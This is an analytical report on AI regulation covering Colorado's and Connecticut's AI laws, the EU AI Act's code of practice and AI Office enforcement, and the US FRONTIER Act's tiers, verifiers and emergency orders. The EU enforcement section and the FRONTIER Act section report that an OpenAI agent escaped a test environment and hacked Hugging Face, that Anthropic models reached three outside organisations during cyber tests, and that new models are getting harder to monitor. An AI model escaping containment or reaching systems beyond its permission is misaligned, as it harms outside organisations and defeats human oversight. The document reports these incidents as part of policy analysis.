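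The new law is stronger in a few places. A human reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and must not simply accept its output. If someone sues for discrimination, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review by January 2027. For this work, his department received $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. With so small a budget, the state is probably not planning many investigations.

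### Connecticut's package

Connecticut had debated a general AI law for several years. In 2025 a bill called SB 2 passed the state Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it for hampering innovation. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the next year's bill replaced a single framework for high-risk AI with separate, more targeted duties. That bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or SB 5, runs to 74 pages. The table lists its main parts.

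| Subject | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Operators must respond to signs of suicide risk and try to prevent romantic or manipulative exchanges with minors | January 2027 |
| Employment decisions | Employers must give notice before software substantially affects hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | October 2027 |
| Frontier models | Developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks | October 2026 |
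| AI-generated content | Services with over a million monthly users must embed data on its origin | October 2026 |
| Social media | Platforms need a parent's consent to show minors personalised feeds | January 2028 |
| Mass layoffs | Employers must tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI | October 2026 |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill at a hearing in March. The legislature gave the bill final approval on 1 May. On 7 May, CCIA asked Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment" (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Lamont signed it, and it became law on 27 May, according to Hunton (2026).

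SB 5 passed without the heaviest duties for software that makes decisions about people. It covers employment but not lending, housing or health care, and it requires neither bias audits nor risk assessments. It gives rejected applicants no right to correct data or ask for human review, so it is weaker than even Colorado's replacement law. Employers still have some reason to test for bias, because using such software is no defence to a discrimination claim and a court may consider the tests as evidence.

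The frontier provisions are also limited. They use the same thresholds as California's SB 53 but include only whistleblower protections. They do not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million in California.

The chatbot rules are much stronger. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and it faces further conditions if it has reason to believe a user is under 18. But the safeguards for minors need only match "industry standards", which operators help to set. A company that supplies a model to other businesses is exempt to the extent that it does not alone decide how they use it, which could spare many frontier developers.

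SB 5 therefore passed partly by dropping duties and partly by adding other subjects. A legislator who cared mostly about children and chatbots had a reason to vote for a bill that also regulated hiring software. It is hard to tell how much the additions helped, because Lamont's known objection was to the earlier bill, and SB 5 had dropped the framework at that bill's centre. SB 5 is broad because it contains many small mandates, each with its own definitions and exemptions, but it gives no official general authority over AI.

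### Passing a broad law and keeping it

Colorado's 2024 Act shows that a broad AI law can pass quickly, without a prior disaster and despite industry opposition. It does not refute the strong form of the claim about narrow mandates, because the attorney general never applied the Act to any decision, so the authority never became strong in practice.

The long delay before the Act took effect did much to weaken its political position. Businesses had to plan for compliance costs before anyone had benefited from the Act's protections, so many people opposed it and few had benefits to lose. The swaps rules were different because banks had already paid to comply with them. Connecticut has also delayed some of the duties in its law, but the whistleblower, layoff and content rules took effect within about four months of signing.

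Passing the broad law may still have helped its supporters. Once it was enacted in May 2024, it would take effect unless the parties agreed on a replacement, so companies that wanted relief had to negotiate with Rodriguez. This could explain why the replacement covers so many industries and keeps the rights to notice, correction and human review. The lawsuits and Weiser's reluctance weakened the threat of the original Act, but the replacement was still far more regulation than Colorado had before 2024.

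### Poor drafting or federal pressure

Some explanations of the Act's failure have little to do with its breadth. Polis's complaint about intent would apply equally to a law that covered only hiring. The Act was also loosely drafted. A system counted as a substantial factor if it "assists" in a decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome, which could include software nobody had really relied on. The replacement requires that the output actually affect the outcome and excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer.

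Unclear drafting only partly explains the retreat, though. The yearly impact assessment was fairly clear, and legislators removed it anyway. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation with people who feared the Act's costs, and says many in the technology industry expected the Act to make companies avoid Colorado. Better definitions would have reduced those costs but not eliminated them.

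Federal pressure is a more serious explanation. Rodriguez introduced the replacement a week after the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, and the new law contains neither the duty nor the diversity exception that the department had attacked. Legislators had failed to agree on amendments in 2025, so the suit may have broken the deadlock. But the session was about to end, and the old Act would have taken effect on 30 June. Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed it, almost two years before anyone sued. The federal government probably affected the timing and some of the content of the new law, but Colorado's own leaders had already begun to retreat from the old one.

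Breadth still mattered, because a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders gives all of them a reason to complain. But Colorado answered most of those complaints by reducing what the companies had to do, and the new bill passed easily even though it still covered most of them. California also made its frontier law acceptable mainly by weakening it, although that law covered only a handful of developers. Neither state tried a duty to prevent discrimination that applied only to hiring, which would be the most informative test of why Colorado failed.

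Colorado's concessions may not have ended the litigation. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's pending challenge could delay the replacement too.

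## The European Union's AI Act and its AI Office

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI used in hiring, lending, schools, policing and machinery. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with the heaviest duties for a few of the most capable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. These duties are the part of the act that most resembles Colorado's AI law, which was broad but narrower than the EU's, and which Colorado replaced before it took effect.

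### A law built around uses

Most governments had responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Commission proposed them in April 2021 and modelled them on EU product safety law. Under that law, manufacturers check a product against technical standards before selling it, and national authorities police the market.

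The bill sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and regulated "high-risk" systems. These included safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, and software used in fields such as employment, credit, education and border control. Their providers would have to manage risks, check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The bill required only disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposed no new duties for most other AI.

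A model that can write code, answer medical questions and rank job applicants has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. The proposal had no separate rules for such models. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, began adding some in late 2021. Their position of December 2022, adopted less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, left the Commission to decide later which high-risk duties would apply. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed requiring every provider of a "foundation model", whatever its size, to reduce foreseeable risks and register the model in an EU database.

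### The dispute over foundation models

The Act needed the consent of both Parliament and the Council, where four countries can block a law if together they have more than 35 percent of the EU's population. By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were close to a compromise with stricter duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. These three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more to block the Act. Parliament's officials left one meeting early because they saw nothing more to discuss.

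In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. (Newsom made a similar argument against SB 1047 a year later.) Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. The governments proposed no penalties at first but were willing to consider them later if developers kept breaking the codes. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the rules.

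The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

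The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add smaller models that are just as capable. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission can also change the threshold through delegated acts, although Parliament or the Council can object. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

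| Side | What it gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Risk duties for every foundation model; a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places | Binding rules for all general-purpose models, with fines |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct with no penalties at first | A high threshold for the heavy duties, a code of practice as a way to comply, lighter duties for most open-source models, and more than two years before any fine |
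| Commission | A law based only on uses | Direct power over the developers of models |

Limiting the heavy duties to a few models clearly helped win over the three governments, but they also had reasons to avoid ending up with no law. Blocking the deal would probably have delayed the whole Act until after the European elections of June 2024, and each country could have written its own AI law in the meantime. If the Commission had proposed the rules for frontier models in a separate bill, the same governments could have killed it without losing anything else they wanted. The rest of the Act therefore probably made those rules easier to pass, which is evidence against the idea that only a narrow request can succeed.

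President Macron criticised the deal within days, and France held out until February 2024, when all 27 governments approved it. Parliament passed the Act in March by 523 votes to 46.

### What the AI Office may do

The AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, is a department of the Commission with no separate legal independence. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in sequence:

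1. The Office can require a provider to hand over technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
2. If that evidence is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern.
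4. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can settle a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Christoph says that fines for withholding information or denying access are capped at 1 percent of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3 percent cap for those violations as for the others.

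Christoph estimates that a fine of three percent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. The power to take a model off the market is also far stronger than any power in SB 53. But a company can release a model without the Office's approval, so the burden of proof is mostly on the regulator, as it was for the FDA in 1906 and the EPA under the 1976 chemicals law.

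### The code of practice

The Act's duties for models are brief and general. For example, a provider must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act does not explain how. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, which they drafted in consultation with companies, civil society groups and academics and completed in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a provider must send the Office a report on each new model's risks before releasing it, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

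The code revived the idea that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, but this time it was backed by law. A company may refuse to sign, but must then show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the AI Act's code of practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety chapter. That chapter gives the AI Office a more specific list of things to ask xAI for than SB 53 gives California.

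In July 2025, before the code was ready, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). They singled out the rules for powerful models and complained that the code went beyond the law. The Commission refused any pause, and the duties for new models took effect that August. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

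### Delay for the high-risk rules

Four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It wanted the duties to start when technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for most sensitive uses. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over AI in regulated products held up a deal in April 2026. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June in a resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

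It set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems generally and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Subject | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All providers, with heavier duties for the few whose models pose systemic risk | Providers and users of AI in many industries |
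| Main harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation | Unsafe products, discrimination and other violations of rights |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | National authorities |
| Detailed guidance | Code of practice, completed in July 2025 | Technical standards, mostly unfinished by mid-2026 |
| Duties start | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Fines possible | From August 2026 | Only after the duties start |

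The delay weakened the high-risk duties less than Colorado weakened its law. Makers of hiring software sold to European employers will still have to examine it for bias, but sixteen months later than planned. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's mandate, which had begun with a single kind of product. The Office now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It gained these responsibilities just before it could impose its first fine, and Christoph warned that they would add to an existing shortage of staff.

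### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already described them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty other companies received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

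The companies that were asked about copyright had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. The safety questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

That last question arose from events in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that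 the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Act may not cover these incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also suggests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told reporters that this puts testing outside the Office's authority. A company should find the exemption much easier to claim for a model it has never released than for one it already sells and is testing again. The Commission can also cite the Act's introductory text, under which providers are expected to take measures throughout a model's life.

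If the lawyers are right, the EU's AI Act, the strongest law on frontier models, has a gap for models used internally. SB 53, a weaker law, partly covers this gap through confidential reports on those models. The gap comes from the Act's origins in product safety, where a product usually endangers the public only after it is sold. Changing the threshold would not close the gap, because the exemption depends on a model's stage of development.

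In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, corrective order or fine under these powers.

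Four months is a short time for EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The Office also generally has to ask for information before it can evaluate a model's compliance. Still, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter, campaigners, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests, pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

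The Office has few people to check those declarations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the New York Times put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Scientific Panel can help, but in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) complained that member states had insisted on at least one expert from each country and reserved 80 percent of the seats for experts from the EU and four neighbouring states. He worried that some small countries would have no suitable specialist in such a young field.

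Political pressure may matter as much as staff. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response, and it would need approval from the Commission's political leaders, who also handle trade with the United States. An independent agency would have been somewhat better protected from this pressure.

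### Narrowness, standards and timing

The EU kept its timetable for a few model developers but delayed its high-risk rules, which cover many more companies. This seems to support narrow mandates. A code for ten developers is easier to write than one for every maker of hiring software, medical devices and industrial robots. The Commission can also supervise those ten itself, while the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries, and some countries were slow to appoint theirs.

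But other broad parts of the Act also went ahead. On 2 August 2026, new transparency rules took effect for chatbots and deepfakes in every industry, and enforcement of the bans on harmful practices began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market got only a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. These rules cover far more companies than the model rules do. A duty to tell users they are talking to a machine is simple enough to follow without a technical standard.

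The lack of standards therefore explains the delay better than breadth does. Under the high-risk rules, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it must decide for itself what counts as adequate testing or human oversight, and risk a fine if an authority disagrees. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025 but fell well behind. The model rules had no official standards either, but the Act let companies rely on a code of practice until standards existed. Legislators had provided no similar code for high-risk systems.

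Breadth contributed to the delay, because standards for dozens of uses take longer to agree on than one code for models. But a law covering only medical software could also have stalled if its duties depended on an unfinished standard. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus linked the delay to the standards, as one would expect if they were the main problem, though the Commission could also have used them as an excuse to give industry what it wanted.

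Industry pressure is the main rival explanation, but size alone does not show which companies had influence. The model rules fall mainly on rich American and Chinese developers, who have no national government in the Council. European carmakers, aircraft makers and banks do have governments there, and several signed the letter of July 2025. Their letter attacked the model rules most directly, but the delay that Parliament and the Council passed applied to high-risk systems, which many European manufacturers make or use. The Omnibus also amended EU laws on machinery and civil aviation. The heavy model rules fell on few of the companies that European governments wanted to protect, whereas narrowing SB 1047 in California left Wiener facing the state's most powerful companies.

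The next deadline should help distinguish between these explanations. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, it will be much harder to attribute the new delay to unfinished standards.

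## The attempt in the US Congress to create a federal frontier AI regulator

Many of the developers that the EU's AI Office supervises are American, but the United States has no federal law on frontier AI. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model and would displace some state laws. By early December, neither the House nor the Senate had voted on it. Trahan was rewriting it after her party, the Democrats, won majorities in both.

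### Early bills and the fight over state laws

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to deal with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks from the largest models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more demanding bill. It would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would cover few companies and has a sponsor from each party, but Congress has not passed it either.

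Other members of Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The total overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Still, few senators were willing to defend a moratorium that offered its opponents almost nothing in place of the state laws.

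President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted, and Butler's group said the commission lacked that power too (Broadband Breakfast). These measures could threaten states, but only Congress or a court could displace their laws. A bill in Congress would need Democratic votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption had to offer Democrats something.

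### The draft of June 2026

Obernolte, a California Republican who studied AI before founding a video game company, had supported the moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state laws, according to Bullock. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she joined because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026.

On 4 June they released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They argued that a law on AI would last only "if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The 269-page draft covered far more than frontier models. It would have doubled the fines for bank fraud and money laundering committed with AI and renewed an expiring law on sharing information about cyberattacks,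 according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also have required companies to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Other sections dealt with schools, research and alliances with foreign governments.

The frontier provisions took much of their language from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and added federal rulemaking. Private organisations licensed by the government would check developers' precautions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, would run the system. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, put CAISI's authorised budget at $100 million a year, nearly seven times its existing $15 million. In return, for three years states could not enforce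 laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court (Broadband Breakfast). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling" (ArcaMax). His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

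### What changed in July

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described as legislative text for one part of the June draft. The table compares the June draft with the July bill. Its entries on the July bill's time limits and preemption come from the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

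| Subject | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Frontier models, jobs, fraud, cybersecurity, schools, research | Frontier models |
| Firms with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Three tiers, set by computation, revenue and spending on AI |
| Harms the safety rules address | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
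| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Rulemaking | Broad, including updates to key definitions | "Narrow", with power to raise thresholds but not lower them |
| Agency | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
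| Expiry | Preemption ends after three years | None listed in the summary |

The bill lost most of its subject matter and displaced fewer state laws, but it gave the government the power to stop a model. The narrower scope and the new power answered different complaints, so one was not clearly traded for the other. State legislators and safety groups had attacked the preemption clause, and narrowing it was a concession to them. The emergency power met another of their requests, since ARI wanted any federal law to include a clear procedure for halting dangerous deployments. Industry got no obvious concessions for accepting a stronger regulator, apart from the removal of the layoff reports and some limits on how the government may use its new power.

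The July bill also makes the regulator somewhat weaker than the June draft did. It omits the draft's authorisation of a yearly budget and its protections for whistleblowers. A new official would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, but the fees she could charge need only cover the cost of registering developers. Congress would have to fund the rest of the office's work separately.

Some safety groups responded more favourably to the new version. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and cited its narrower preemption (Capitol Releases). ARI was more cautious in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

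### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by size, measured by the money they and their affiliates earned and spent over the past 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
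| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government; report on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

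A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in revenue would have been well below the June draft's revenue threshold. Under the July bill, it would be a large developer and would need a safety framework and an audit. The July bill therefore applies the basic duties to more companies, but it limits the most demanding requirement, a licensed verifier, to the very largest developers, whereas the June draft applied it to every large developer.

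Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As in California, a smaller company whose specialised model used less computation would have no duties under the bill.

### Licensed verifiers

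An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, checks whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of this second check, so a vague framework could satisfy that law but fail the verifier's assessment.

A verifier must report at least every six months, and the bill sets a timetable for what follows:

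1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
3. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

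If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier can also examine models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a more dangerous model by predicting greater benefits, which are hard to check before release. The 1976 chemicals law also made the EPA weigh benefits against risks, and the agency struggled to prove its case. Under the proposal in Congress, a private verifier makes the first judgment, following minimum requirements that the government writes.

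Bullock complained that the June draft was unclear about what would happen if a developer ignored its verifier. The July text only partly resolves this. It allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but sets no express penalty for rejecting the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrections are mandatory, so a determined official could use them to close this gap if the courts agreed.

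Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as they will with auditors in Illinois. The bill tries to prevent leniency by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only if its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to enter such a risky business. With lawsuits so restricted, however, the quality of the checks would depend heavily on how willing the Under Secretary was to revoke licences.

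The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. An administration that disliked the system could delay the duty for years by licensing no verifiers. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

### "Narrow" rulemaking

The bill's rulemaking authority is fairly broad, although Trahan's office describes it as narrow. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, review them every year and write any other rules the licensing system reasonably needs. The government could use this authority to require xAI to explain its precautions in as much detail as its competitors do. Under California's SB 53, no official has comparable power.

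The main limit is that the Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the computation, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered. Without a new law, the mandate could therefore only become narrower. She must consider improvements in training efficiency, although these would usually be a reason to lower the computation threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

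### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A provisional order followed directly by a final one could stop a model for about four and a half months.

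An order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. This is a strong power, but unlike the maker of a new medicine, which needs FDA approval, a developer would not need permission to release a model, and the government would have to prove the danger.

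To issue an emergency order, the government would also have to show that the danger was very large. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report, including loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, require no harm. But an order requires a present or impending risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The government could therefore learn of a dangerous pattern from these reports and still have no emergency power until the risk reached that threshold.

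The emergency section would also take power away from other officials, because it would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls, which Congress did not write for this purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw a model. Bullock criticised that decision for its doubtful legal basis and lack of due process. The bill's requirements for hearings, written findings and time limits address much the same complaint.

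This episode probably explains the new section better than the escape of an OpenAI system from its test environment, which became news the week the bill was introduced. The bill's text is dated 22 July, which left little time to draft such a detailed procedure in response to the escape. In a release from Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, another cosponsor, did cite the escape as a reason for transparency.

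Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. It also covers risks of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards, which matters if a model is already causing harm. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

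### One-to-one preemption

Bullock judged that the June draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced too much state law. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on a subject only where it replaces them with strong federal rules. For example, federal audits would replace those required by state laws on catastrophic risk, while state laws on children's chatbots would remain because the federal bill did not cover them.

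Some commentators thought the June draft already worked this way, but Bullock doubted that courts would agree. He compared the draft with a case about a California law against selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that banning those sales amounted to regulating slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law that companies could obey only by changing how they trained a model might count as regulating development, even if it was written as a rule about use. Bullock expected the draft to displace part of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement law, and possibly state chatbot laws. He worried even more that it would block stricter laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

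The July bill came much closer to his proposal. On 19 November Trahan went further and published a summary of a revision with floor preemption, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table shows the likely effect of each version on four kinds of state law.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety duties weaker than the federal ones | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Displaced |
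| Frontier safety duties stricter than the federal ones | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Kept |
| Public summaries of training data | Displaced for three years | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Chatbot rules for children | Disputed | Kept | Probably kept |

The July clause is still not quite one-to-one. It bars "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on the three subjects, though Trahan's summary gives California's existing SB 53 as an example of what it targets. If the Under Secretary raised the thresholds, some companies would no longer have federal duties, but the states might still be unable to regulate them. The summary also includes no requirement that the federal rules be working before preemption begins. Under the chemicals law of 2016, by contrast, states lose authority over a chemical only as the EPA acts on it.

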